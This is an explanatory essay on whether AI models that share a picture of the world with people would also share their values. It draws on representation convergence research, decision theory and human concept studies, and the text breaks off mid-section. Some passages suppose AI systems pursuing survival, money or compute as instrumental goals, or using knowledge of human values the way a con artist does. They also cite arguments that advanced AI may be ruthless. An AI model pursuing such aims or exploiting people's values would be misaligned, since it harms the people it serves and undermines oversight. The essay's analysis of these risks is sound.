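# People who share a model of the world but not values, as an analogy for AI

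## The analogy and the argument built on it

People perceive and predict the world in much the same way, yet they want different things and disagree about right and wrong. Some writers conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) models could likewise develop similar pictures of the world without sharing goals with each other or with people. The argument bears on a current dispute, because researchers have found signs that AI models' pictures of the world do become more alike as the models improve, and some have hoped that good values would come with the shared picture.

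Two moral philosophers could agree on every relevant fact and still want opposite outcomes. Suppose one is a classical utilitarian, who thinks the best future is the one with the largest balance of pleasure over suffering, and the other is a strict negative utilitarian, who thinks only the amount of suffering counts. Both know that the future will hold far more happiness than pain, and that pressing a certain button would end all conscious life instantly and painlessly. The negative utilitarian wants to press it because nobody would ever suffer again. The classical utilitarian wants to prevent that because the world would lose all the happiness to come. It is hard to think of a further fact about the button that would settle their disagreement.

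In the essay *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), the philosopher Carlsmith uses these two outlooks to make a point about AI. People who hold them have the same kind of body, genes and brain, and often the same style of thinking and the same favourite blogs. If each had the power to remake the universe, they would still aim for opposite extremes, one for bliss and the other for nothingness.

The two philosophers have the same *world model*, at least about the button, but different *values*. An agent's world model is what it uses to judge what is true and predict the results of actions, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. Its values are the things it wants for their own sake and how it ranks outcomes, including its ethics.

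### What it means for two networks to represent the world alike

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, turns each input into a long list of numbers, each recording how strongly one artificial neuron responds. That list is the network's *representation* of the input, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Within a single network, similar inputs get arrows that point in similar directions. In a language model, for example, the arrow for "dog" is close to those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

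Comparing two networks is harder, because a direction has meaning only within the network that uses it. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that if the same training is run twice on the same data, the arrow for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, since each run starts from random numbers. But the pattern of relations among the arrows stays the same, so researchers compare those patterns. They check whether one network places "apple" about as close to "orange" as the other does, and whether this holds for many such pairs. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described the method to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

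*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea precisely. A representation is a function f that assigns a vector f(x) to each input x. The similarity of two inputs is the inner product K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, and the function K is the network's kernel. Two networks are aligned to the degree that their kernels agree. (Elsewhere in AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue what people want.) To measure alignment, the experiments list each input's k nearest neighbours according to each network and calculate the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Averaging over all inputs gives a score between 0 and 1. To compare a vision model with a language model, the experiments give the vision model a picture and the language model its caption.

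### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and they conjecture that a network that learns from enough of them recovers something about the world that produced them.

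Their explanation starts from how developers train networks. Training searches a set of possible functions for one with a low error on the training data, usually with an explicit or built-in preference for simple functions. The authors find a *convergence pressure* in each part of this process, meaning something that pushes separate models towards the same solution.

The pressure of task generality comes from the error term. Every training example and every task constrains the representation, and the more constraints there are, the fewer representations can satisfy them all. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs might rely on the shape of the ears. One that must also describe the scene, judge distances and answer questions about what happens next has much less room for an idiosyncratic representation. Huh and colleagues count language modelling as a very broad set of tasks, which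 would put large language models under this pressure even before anyone trains them for particular jobs.

A model's capacity determines the set of functions that training can search. If a best representation exists, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks will then learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and so to converge on it even if their designs differ.

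However, a huge network can fit the same data in many ways, some of them very complicated, so greater capacity could just as well make networks less alike. The paper's answer is that deep networks have a simplicity bias. They tend towards simple fits even without an added penalty for complexity, and the paper's hypothesis is that this bias grows with size.

The evidence on how far models have converged is mixed. Huh and colleagues found that vision and language models align better as they become more capable, but the models reach only 0.16 out of a possible 1 on their measure, and they leave open whether that counts as strong or weak. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), from Maria Brbić's group at EPFL in Lausanne, proposes a more modest "Aristotelian" version. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, the group corrected for biases in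 the measures and found that models agree locally, on which things are neighbours, but not on the global layout.

All of this concerns representations. Huh and colleagues make no claim that networks are converging on goals, and their account of where convergence would end shows how far apart the two subjects are. They imagine a simplified world of discrete events, each of which shows up in images and in text without loss of information. In such a world, they show, a certain family of learning methods (the kind that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together) arrives at the same kernel from either medium. In that kernel the similarity of two events a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

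log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) ]

The quantity is high when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. A kernel of this sort can capture facts about the world, such as that smoke goes with fire and that people run from fires. It does not rank a world with fires above or below a world without them.

*An Ontology of Representations* (Stakenborg, 2026) sets out a hopeful argument about AI values in order to question it. According to the argument, a system that models the human world accurately should form a representation of what people value, so the remaining work would be to find and use that representation instead of building one from scratch. The comparison with people casts doubt on the last step, because a person can know what somebody values without valuing it. A good con artist, for example, knows very well what the victim cares about. Stoehler, in a short post on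 the web forum LessWrong, expects the same of advanced AI, on the grounds that all smart agents eventually learn what the people around them want, just as they learn algebra, and can use either kind of knowledge for their own purposes.

### The argument in numbered premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People largely share a world model.
2. People's values still differ widely, and not only because people disagree about the facts.
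3. So, in people, what makes world models alike does not make values alike.
4. AI models resemble people in the respects that matter here.

Conclusion: similar representations in AI models give little reason to expect similar goals.

Premise 1 seems safe for subjects like bridges and weather, but less so for the matters people fight over. A more principled reason to doubt it is that goals may shape world models. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a good representation captures the differences that matter for a system's goals, so a bat's and a bee's representations share structure where their ways of life overlap and differ elsewhere. If that is right, similar world models are some evidence of similar goals, which is the opposite of what the argument needs. That evidence may be weak, though, since two chess players want opposite results but need much the same picture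 of the board.

The argument relies more on the second half of premise 2 than on the first. Many disagreements that look moral depend on facts, such as whether a punishment deters crime. If every such disagreement did, a complete, shared model of the world would end them all, and human disagreement would be no evidence about agents that had such a model.

Premise 3 follows from the two before it if it claims only that whatever brings people's world models together is not enough to bring their values together. Carlsmith quotes a reason from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When a belief is wrong, Yudkowsky writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Nothing similar corrects the choice of a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an agent's preferences). Someone who misjudges the strength of a bridge finds out, but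 a classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian can disagree for a lifetime without an experiment proving either wrong. Other forces, such as parents and laws, do influence people's values, but they need not push everyone in the same direction, and they are not the forces that make beliefs accurate.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. People get their values through genes and upbringing. A language model gets whatever values it has through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text, and *post-training*, in which developers use demonstrations, ratings or task rewards to shape how it behaves. Whether these differences count as "respects that matter" depends on what one uses the analogy for.

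### Counterexample or forecast

Used as a counterexample, the analogy counts only against the claim that a shared world model guarantees shared values. One case is enough to refute that claim, and the two philosophers provide it. The argument then doesn't need premise 4, because a claim about all agents is false if it is false of people, however little AI models resemble them. It doesn't need the word "widely" in premise 2 either. Someone who wants to keep the guarantee has to deny that the philosophers really share a world model, for instance by holding that there are moral facts and that one of the two has missed some.

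People who share a model of the world but not values are a counterexample only to the claim that shared world models guarantee shared values. Shared world models could still make shared values likely, just as smoking is a good predictor of lung cancer even though some smokers never get it.

Using the analogy to forecast how much AI values will differ requires a strong form of premise 4 and an estimate of how much values vary among people who agree on the facts. It also requires some idea of whether AI models vary more or less than people do in whatever causes that variation.

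The conclusion as worded above, that similar representations are not much evidence of similar goals, falls between these uses. A single counterexample cannot establish it. But the conclusion doesn't imply that goals will differ, because something else might make them alike. For example, two companies could train their models to follow nearly the same written rules, and the models might then share goals for reasons unrelated to how they represent the world. Even if all four premises hold, the argument removes only one reason to expect similar goals.

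### Agreement among AI models and agreement with people

Whether AI models will agree with each other is a separate question from whether they will agree with people, though discussions of the analogy often conflate the two. A million copies of one model with the same mistaken aim would agree with each other and with no one else. AI models might also conflict because each one shares the values of a different person. Carlsmith notes that complete egoists are at odds because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally; an assistant faithful to Bob and another faithful to Sally would have the same conflict. And because people disagree, "agreeing with people" can only mean something looser, such as having values within the range that people hold.

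Writers extend the analogy in opposite directions. One group stresses what AI models lack. Stoehler argues that human beings end up with similar goals because they start out with very similar impulses and ways of reflecting on them. An AI system has a different architecture, and training data in place of genes and environment, so its impulses have no single natural solution to converge on. Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, that humans differ from one another to some extent but AI algorithms differ far more, and that evolution gave humans social instincts that nobody yet knows how to build into an AI. On this view, AI models will differ from people more than people differ from each other, so human disagreement understates the problem. Carlsmith agrees that AI models lack the bodies, genes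 and upbringing that people have in common, but warns that nobody has shown these would be enough to keep people together either if each person's values were pushed to their limit.

The other extension starts from the training data that AI models share. Stakenborg points out that the big training collections, such as web crawls, Wikipedia and stores of computer code, are snapshots of one source, the human internet. No two people, not even twins, share an upbringing to anything like that degree. By this reasoning, AI models should differ from each other less than people do, and at least one test fits that prediction. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that ten language models made near-identical choices on 3,000 everyday dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair, while people's choices varied.

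Both extensions could be right, since AI models might closely resemble each other while differing greatly from any human being. But they conflict over language models, which all learn from text written by people, so the training that makes them similar to each other may also make them similar to us. Byrnes accepts this for systems that get their abilities mainly by imitating people, and does not expect such systems to be ruthless by default. Byrnes is worried about systems that get their power by searching for whatever actions bring about an outcome, which Byrnes thinks any superintelligence will have to do. Stakenborg, who is arguing about representations and not about goals, similarly cautions that AI models resemble us because of how developers currently train them, and that developers can change this.

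## How two agents can agree on the facts and want different things

The two philosophers with the button are an unusual pair, but ordinary choices have the same two ingredients. Expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose rationally when the results are uncertain, keeps the ingredients apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the theory needs a probability function, which assigns numbers between 0 and 1, alongside the agent's utility function. The two combine into an expected utility for each action:

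EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the products, then picks the action with the largest total. The probabilities belong to the agent's world model and the utilities to its values.

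### A farmer, an angler and a dam

Suppose the residents of a valley have to vote on damming their river, and they all accept the engineers' estimates. With a dam, the chance of a serious flood is 0.02 and the chance that the fish survive is 0.1. Without one, the chances are 0.2 and 0.9. A farmer with fields beside the river gives a flood a utility of −100 and the survival of the fish +5. An angler gives them −20 and +30. If both things happen, each person adds the two utilities.

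| | With the dam | Without the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the fish survive | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Farmer's expected utility | −1.5 | −15.5 |
| Angler's expected utility | 2.6 | 23 |

The farmer's figure for the dam is 0.02 × (−100) + 0.1 × 5 = −1.5. The farmer votes for the dam and the angler votes against it, though they agree on every probability.

Better flood forecasts would not change the angler's mind. If the engineers found that a flood was certain without the dam, the angler's figure for the undammed river would fall to −20 + 27 = 7, still well above the 2.6 for the dam. The farmer would likewise want the dam even if it were sure to kill all the fish and they were sure to live without it (−2 with the dam, −15 without).

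A second farmer has the same utilities as the first but thinks the chance of a flood without the dam is only 0.03. For this farmer, the undammed river has an expected utility of 1.5, so the farmer votes with the angler. Flood records could change this vote, because the farmer would prefer the dam if they put the chance of a flood above 0.06.

People with different utilities can also vote the same way. If the dam had a fish ladder that kept the fish's chance at 0.9, the angler would get 26.6 with the dam and 23 without, and would vote for it along with the farmer. So we can't reliably tell from votes alone whether two people share a world model, values, both or neither.

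The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four main challenges to the theory: infinite value, goods that nobody can rank against each other, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. These raise doubts about whether single numbers can express beliefs and values, and about how to combine the two. None of them is a reason to think that the farmer and the angler would agree about the dam just because they agreed about the river.

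### Two agents with exactly the same world model

Neighbours in a valley never share a world model completely, so a hidden difference of belief could explain any quarrel between them. A theoretical example avoids this problem. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It uses these programs to predict what each course of action would lead to, then chooses the course with the highest expected reward.

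Two AIXI agents with the same observations but different reward functions make identical predictions, because the reward plays no part in prediction. If one is rewarded for dry fields and the other for fish, they will still make different plans, and they might end up fighting over the river. Nobody can build AIXI, and once the two agents begin to act, they will see different things and their predictions will start to differ in detail. Still, the example shows that two agents can share a world model and have different values without any inconsistency.

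The AI researcher Jacob Cannell, who argued by 2015 that artificial networks would come to represent the world much as brains do, accepts all of this and cites people as a further example. His optimism comes instead from language models learning to reproduce the products of human thought, which contain plans and value judgements as well as facts. A model can therefore absorb some human values, and developers can influence which ones by choosing the text, though Cannell does not think this guarantees anything.

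### Why evidence corrects beliefs and leaves values alone

Yudkowsky's remark about reality hitting back comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will go badly, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. In item 21, he argues that a question like "what is the environment really like?" has something close to a single answer, and that even a simple training process will push a system towards it. Training compares a predictor's forecast with what happened and adjusts the network to shrink the error. This corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs as well as false beliefs, because a faulty method keeps producing bad forecasts.

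The choice of a utility function, by contrast, has "unbounded degrees of freedom". Many different utility functions are stable, meaning that an agent who has one will still endorse it after careful thought. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian may each have a stable utility function.

Training corrects behaviour, since people can mark down answers they dislike, but Yudkowsky worries about how much it leaves undetermined about a system's values. If developers train a system to manage rivers, and on all hundred rivers in the training data the fish do well exactly when the anglers are content, then a system that values the fish and one that values contented anglers will make the same decisions and get the same scores. If the anglers on the next river would be just as happy with a stocked pond, the system that values contented anglers lets the river die.

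Two theories can also fit the same hundred rivers and give different forecasts for the next one, but a system with the wrong theory will be surprised by that river. It then has a reason to correct itself, since accurate forecasts help with almost any aim. A system with the wrong values gets what it wants at the next river, so only somebody who wants something else will see a mistake. Yudkowsky supports this asymmetry between beliefs and values with an abstract argument and one historical case, the evolution of human beings, so this support doesn't settle how often training in practice leaves a model with values that its developers would reject.

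In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considers two idealised reasoners who start with the same probabilities (their *priors*) and then learn different things. A fact is common knowledge between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

The proof starts with all the situations that the pair's common knowledge leaves open and divides them into the groups that the first person can tell apart. This person must assign the event the same probability in every group, say 0.3, because otherwise that probability would not be common knowledge. Averaging over the groups then gives the event a probability of 0.3 across all the open situations. The same reasoning with the second person's groups gives the second person's probability. Because the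 two share a prior, the event has only one probability across those situations, so their probabilities match.

No similar result holds for utilities. The farmer and the angler can each publish their utilities, read the other's, and know that the other has read theirs, without either learning anything that bears on how much a trout is worth. The proof does extend to *expected* utilities, because its averaging step works for any quantity that depends on the situation, but only if the two people start with the same utility function, which is what they disagree about.

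Aumann's theorem assumes a shared prior, so it does not show that all rational agents must agree about the facts. A stronger contrast between beliefs and values is that evidence reduces disagreements caused by different priors, but no amount of evidence does the same for differences in utilities. Someone who thinks a coin is fair and someone who suspects a bias will have nearly the same estimate of the chance of heads after seeing ten thousand tosses, unless one of them had ruled out the truth from the start.

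### Competence at many goals requires a world model

We can also expect capable agents to have similar world models because they could not be capable without accurate ones. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their setup has a finite number of states, and each action moves the world from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent receives its goal as an instruction rather than through a reward, and a goal can combine up to n sub-goals in order, with alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its tolerated failure rate.

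The world's probabilities can then be worked out from the agent's choices alone, by giving it goals that work like bets. Say one wants to know the chance P that pulling a lever opens a gate. The agent gets an either-or goal: pull the lever n times, and have the gate open either at most k times or more than k times, committing to one or the other with its first action. A competent agent will tend to commit to the likelier alternative. When k is low it bets on "more than k", and as k rises there comes a point where it switches. That point lies close to n × P, so dividing by n gives an estimate of P. The error of the estimate is at most

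√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent does half as well as the best possible one on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, its choices reveal a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. The paper also tests the idea on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next state can be perfect at its goals while its choices reveal nothing about the world's probabilities.

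Cifuentes (2026) has since extended the result to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their world (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*). Cifuentes also shows that the result holds for agents that are competent at a much smaller set of goals.

These agents take their goal as an input, which matters for the analogy. The robot with the accurate model of the workshop will mend the machine or wreck it, depending on the instruction. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model helps with any well-defined objective. The theorem implies that two agents competent across the same wide range of goals must encode nearly the same world model, but it does not limit which of those goals either would pursue if left to choose. It also leaves open whether an agent uses the model to plan, since it proves only that the agent's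 behaviour contains the information.

### Wanting the same money

Whether two agents want the same thing is less simple than the dam example suggests. Suppose two sisters inherit a house. One wants to give her share to a cancer laboratory and the other wants to buy a yacht. Both want the highest possible price, so they hire the same estate agent, repaint the same rooms and turn down the same low offers. Until the money arrives, an observer could not tell from their actions that their final goals have nothing in common. The money is an instrumental goal for each of them.

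Agreement of this kind is easy to reach, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Yudkowsky's example, in the list that MIRI hosts, is that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". AI models that all sought money, computing power or their own survival would not share values just because of that. They might well be rivals, as the sisters become if the will is vague about who gets what.

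People also commonly share values but disagree about the facts. Two parents who want a healthy child above all can fight bitterly about a vaccine because they disagree about its risks. They share the final goal and differ over an instrumental one, so evidence could help them agree.

### Wanting the same thing for oneself

Ana and Ben each want their own child to thrive, and the good school nearby has one place left. They would describe their goal in the same words, but "my child" means Ana's daughter when Ana says it and Ben's son when Ben does. Their values therefore conflict as rankings of outcomes, like those of the egoists Bob and Sally. Ana's utility function ranks the outcome in which her daughter gets the place above the one in which Ben's son does, and Ben's ranks them the other way round.

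Whether Ana and Ben share a value therefore depends on whether one compares the sentences or the rankings. The rankings are what matter for predicting whether agents will come into conflict. Parents competing for the same school place would agree almost perfectly in a survey that asked how much they care about their families. Ana and Ben may also both believe that every child deserves a decent education, a value that is the same whoever holds it, so they can agree on one thing they care about and compete over another.

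Even perfect copies of an agent can want different things if each one's goal is about itself. Two copies of a program whose only goal was "keep me running" would have the same world model and the same goal, word for word, but they would compete for the last available server.

### Knowing a value and holding it

A con artist understands the victim's wishes and uses them, so the con artist's world model includes other people's values. Some researchers describe psychopathy in a similar way, as knowing what others count as wrong without caring. An agent that is trying to do what people want also needs this knowledge.

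Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that an AI system has to share people's concepts before anyone can hope to give it their values. One of their examples is a young child who sees the same amount of juice poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall one holds more. An adult and the child may have trouble agreeing on a fair split of the juice, although both want one, because the child lacks the concept of volume. The paper also cites a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of jaywalking.

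Rane and colleagues acknowledge that shared concepts are not enough, since people who have them still disagree about values "strongly, and often violently". They present shared concepts as a prerequisite for shared values, but one might doubt even that, since a child can split juice fairly by counting out equal spoonfuls without understanding volume.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tests a related idea. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and loyalty. People also judged how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers collected similarity scores for the same actions from 16 language-embedding models and several GPT models, and measured how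 closely each model's scores matched the human ones. They gave each set of scores to a simple learning program that predicts an action's rating from the ratings of actions scored as similar to it.

Each program had 1,000 turns. On each turn it chose from a random handful of actions and received the human rating, plus a little noise, as its reward. It could learn from only 25 of the 50 actions. Afterwards the researchers switched off the learning and had it choose among the other 25.

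Programs with more human-like similarity scores did better on the unfamiliar actions. The correlation between human-likeness and average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. Human-likeness did not help significantly with ratings of how difficult an action was, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. During the learning phase, the correlation was also weaker (0.36 for morality), and on four of the ten scales, including morality, the more human-like programs took slightly more bad actions. A control experiment replaced the human ratings with the number of characters in each description. Similarity scores based on length then did better than the human ones, though they worked very poorly for learning morality. So human-like representations are suited to human judgements rather than better for every task.

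The evidence is limited to 50 actions from one category, rated by English speakers in the United States. The more important limit is that the researchers supplied the values as the reward. A program of this type predicts the rating of a new action as a weighted sum of the ratings it has seen, with weights set by the similarity scores, so reversing the sign of every rating would reverse every prediction. Wynn and colleagues did not run that version, but their formula implies that a program with human-like representations would then be especially good at finding the actions people condemn. Shared representations make human values easier to teach, but they would also make the reverse of those values easier to teach. The paper calls them helpful "although not sufficient".

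### Behaviour does not reveal which part is which

The argument so far assumes that an agent has separate probabilities and utilities. One objection is that its choices never show how to separate them. Suppose a farmer must sow either the low field or the high field before knowing whether the spring will be wet, and thinks a wet spring has a probability of 0.2. The low field gives a utility of −10 in a wet spring and 5 in a dry one, and the high field gives 1 either way. The low field has an expected utility of 2 and the high field 1, so the farmer sows the low one.

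A neighbour gives a wet spring a higher probability, 0.5, but cares less about what happens in wet years. For this neighbour the low field gives −4 in a wet spring and 8 in a dry one, and the high field gives 0.4 or 1.6. The expected utilities are again 2 and 1. In general, multiplying each state's probability by a positive number k and dividing all the utilities in that state by the same k leaves every choice the same, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. Here k is 2.5 for wet springs and 0.625 for dry ones. The two farmers will make the same decision about any field.

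Economists and philosophers often cite a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage as showing that a rational agent's choices fix its probabilities uniquely. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) points out that they do so only if the value of a result does not depend on the state in which it occurs, and that we can't tell from choices whether this is so. By rescaling the values in each state, one can assign the same probabilities to all of Savage's agents, however differently they behave. One could then claim that everyone has the same world model and that every human quarrel is about values.

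The rescaling doesn't always work in the other direction. If it could turn every difference in values into a difference in beliefs, the argument from human disagreement would be in trouble. Baccelli points out that the rescaling never changes the order in which an agent ranks results within a state, except in states that the agent considers impossible. The farmer by the river prefers dry fields and dead fish (0) to a flood with living fish (−95), while the angler prefers the flood (10 against 0). Changing the probabilities can't reverse either preference. The same holds for the two utilitarians, who disagree about which of two fully described futures is better.

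Treating "how good this outcome is" as one more fact about the world relabels the dispute between the farmer and the angler without making it easier to settle. Both would then want the most goodness and disagree about which outcome has more of it, but by assumption they already agree on everything that an observation could check.

The objection is a serious problem for attempts to measure values. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of behaviour, goal and world model, in which any two allow one to infer the third, at least in part, so behaviour alone leaves both the goal and the world model unknown. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that the problem is worse when an agent may also be irrational, because the same behaviour could come from a good planner with one goal or a perfectly bad planner with the opposite goal. The counterexample of the two philosophers avoids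 these problems because it stipulates what each believes and wants. Estimates of how much real people or AI models differ in their values have to draw on more than their choices, such as what they say they expect to happen.

### Goals may decide what an agent notices

Calculating expected utility requires a list of possible outcomes. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that this list comes from the agent's goals. The idea is close to the Umwelt hypothesis, which holds that different species, such as bats and bees, perceive the same environment differently. A person crossing a busy road needs to know where the crossing is and whether the light is green. The same person trying to hail a taxi needs to know which cars are taxis and which of those are free.

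Amir and colleagues formalize the idea by defining a goal as a ranking of possible streams of experience (strictly, of probability distributions over them). Streams that the goal ranks as equal form one class, and these classes are the states of the world as the agent represents it. If you want to walk to the park and six routes lead there, all six belong to one class. If you also want a coffee on the way, they split into those that pass your favourite café and those that don't. On this account, facts and values arise together, and it makes little sense to hold one fixed while varying the other.

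There is some evidence from the brain that an animal's goals shape its model of the world. Neuroscientists first thought that grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are, recorded a neutral geometry, but later found that these cells adapt to the animal's current goal. However, Amir and colleagues call their own predictions about the brain speculative, and maps that adjust to different goals may still describe the same landscape. An angler who knows where the trout spawn and a farmer who knows which field floods first can learn what the other knows without giving up any beliefs.

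The objection also weakens as agents become more general. An agent with one narrow goal can ignore most of the world, but the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that an agent competent at a wide range of goals that take many steps cannot. Its model of the world will still have gaps, particularly about rare events. The theorem also takes the list of states as given, so it does not show that two general agents would divide the world into the same states.

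Even if goals completely determined representations, opposite goals could lead to the same one, as the two chess players suggest. Reversing a ranking leaves tied items tied, so the classes do not change. Someone trying to give up coffee, who wants to reach the park without passing the café, has to sort the six routes into the same two groups as the person who wants a cup.

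## How far people, and AI models, share a model of the world

The example stipulated that the farmer and the angler both accepted the engineers' estimates, so they shared a world model. Premise 1 makes a similar claim about real people, but they agree much more about some things than others. Nearly everyone expects a dropped cup to fall. Fewer agree on whether a tomato is a vegetable, a question that once reached the US Supreme Court, and economists still argue about whether immigration lowers wages. So it helps to look separately at perception and everyday physics, the meanings of words, and beliefs about what causes what in society.

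### Perception and everyday physics

In 2004 the neuroscientist Uri Hasson and colleagues scanned the brains of five people while they watched half an hour of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. They used the activity in one person's brain to predict activity at the same place in another's. The predictions worked in the areas that process sight and sound, and in some areas that combine information from several senses. The viewers could look wherever they liked, so the match did not come from instructions about what to attend to. But five people is a small sample, and brains can respond similarly without the viewers understanding the film in the same way.

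Some expectations about objects appear within months of birth. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge until the infants lost interest. The researchers then put a box in the screen's path. The screen either stopped when it reached the box or kept going through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already tired of the full swing. The usual interpretation is that they expected the hidden box to still be there and to be solid. Some psychologists prefer the simpler explanation that infants just like to look at the longer movement.

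Comparisons across cultures also find agreement, though it is incomplete. For the World Color Survey, researchers asked speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 24 for each, to name the colours of 330 chips. Paul Kay and Terry Regier reported in 2003 that the centres of the named colours fall in similar places across these languages, and near those in the languages of industrial societies. But the languages differ in how many colours they name, and many have one word that covers both green and blue, so people who see much the same colours can still sort them differently.

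### Ten to thirty kinds of finch

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as the finch, and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals. For each pair, they chose the one more similar to the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers asked every question twice, and each time had people guess how many others out of 100 would agree with them.

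People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not choosing at random. The paper reports that two different people agreed only 50% of the time, with rates from 33% to 62% depending on the concept, but these figures cannot measure simple agreement. If a share p of people choose the first of two answers, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half, so a rate of 33% is impossible. An average of exactly 50% would require every question to split people evenly, yet the paper also reports questions on which more than 80% gave the same answer. The true rate of agreement must therefore be higher than 50%.

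The estimate of how many variants of a concept exist does not depend on that figure. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to infer, for each word, whether people's sets of 36 answers were noisy copies of one pattern or of several. They set the noise level from the repeated questions, so two people with the same concept should still differ on about 12% of answers, or four of the 36. They also gave the model a prior towards fewer variants, so it adds a variant only if doing so explains the answers much better.

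For example, in a group of ten people, the paper's formulas initially make it 630 times more probable that all ten share one concept than that they split into any particular two groups of five. Suppose the same two groups of five give opposite answers on some questions, and all ten people agree on the rest. Each question that divides the groups multiplies the odds of the split over a single concept by about 1,360, and each unanimous question divides those odds by about 2.4. The split is therefore more probable if the groups disagree on at least five of the 36 questions. A question on which only one person disagrees does not support the split, so scattered slips do not lead the model to infer a second concept.

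With 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 variants for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many more exist in the whole population, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method ecologists use to count species. A sample in which many variants have only one holder has probably missed others. In its basic form, the method therefore adds about f₁² / 2f₂ to the number observed, where f₁ is the number of variants with one holder and f₂ the number with two. For example, if a sample has eight variants, four with one holder and two with two, the estimate is about twelve. Marti and colleagues' estimates ranged from about 5 to 50, which they summarize as at least ten to thirty variants for even common nouns.

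The chance that two random people share a variant was 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians. On most questions, people guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, whatever the real share was.

A second experiment gave similar numbers with a different method. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or politicians, and 1,000 others judged whether each of 105 adjectives applied. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The model found 6 to 11 variants for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

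### Do forced choices exaggerate the differences?

The finch question has a fairly obvious answer, but others do not. A penguin is like a chicken because both are birds, and like a whale because both swim in cold seas. Two people could know all of this and weigh the two similarities almost equally. If one leaned slightly towards the chicken and the other slightly towards the whale, they would give opposite answers, because the design has no option for "about the same".

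Repeating the questions only partly guards against this. Someone with no real leaning should often change their answer, and most people did not. But the repeats came in the same session, when people could still remember a rule they had settled on, so some of the variants are probably differences in emphasis between people who believe the same things about penguins. Marti and colleagues think their count is more likely too low than too high, because 36 questions can't reveal every difference. Both could be true if people differ in many small ways and few large ones.

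In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tested how much of people's disagreement comes from ambiguous cases. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces one feature at a time, each passing the face on to the next person. Some tried to make the face as happy as possible, some as sad, and some as hard to read. Another 684 people then rated the resulting faces for six emotions.

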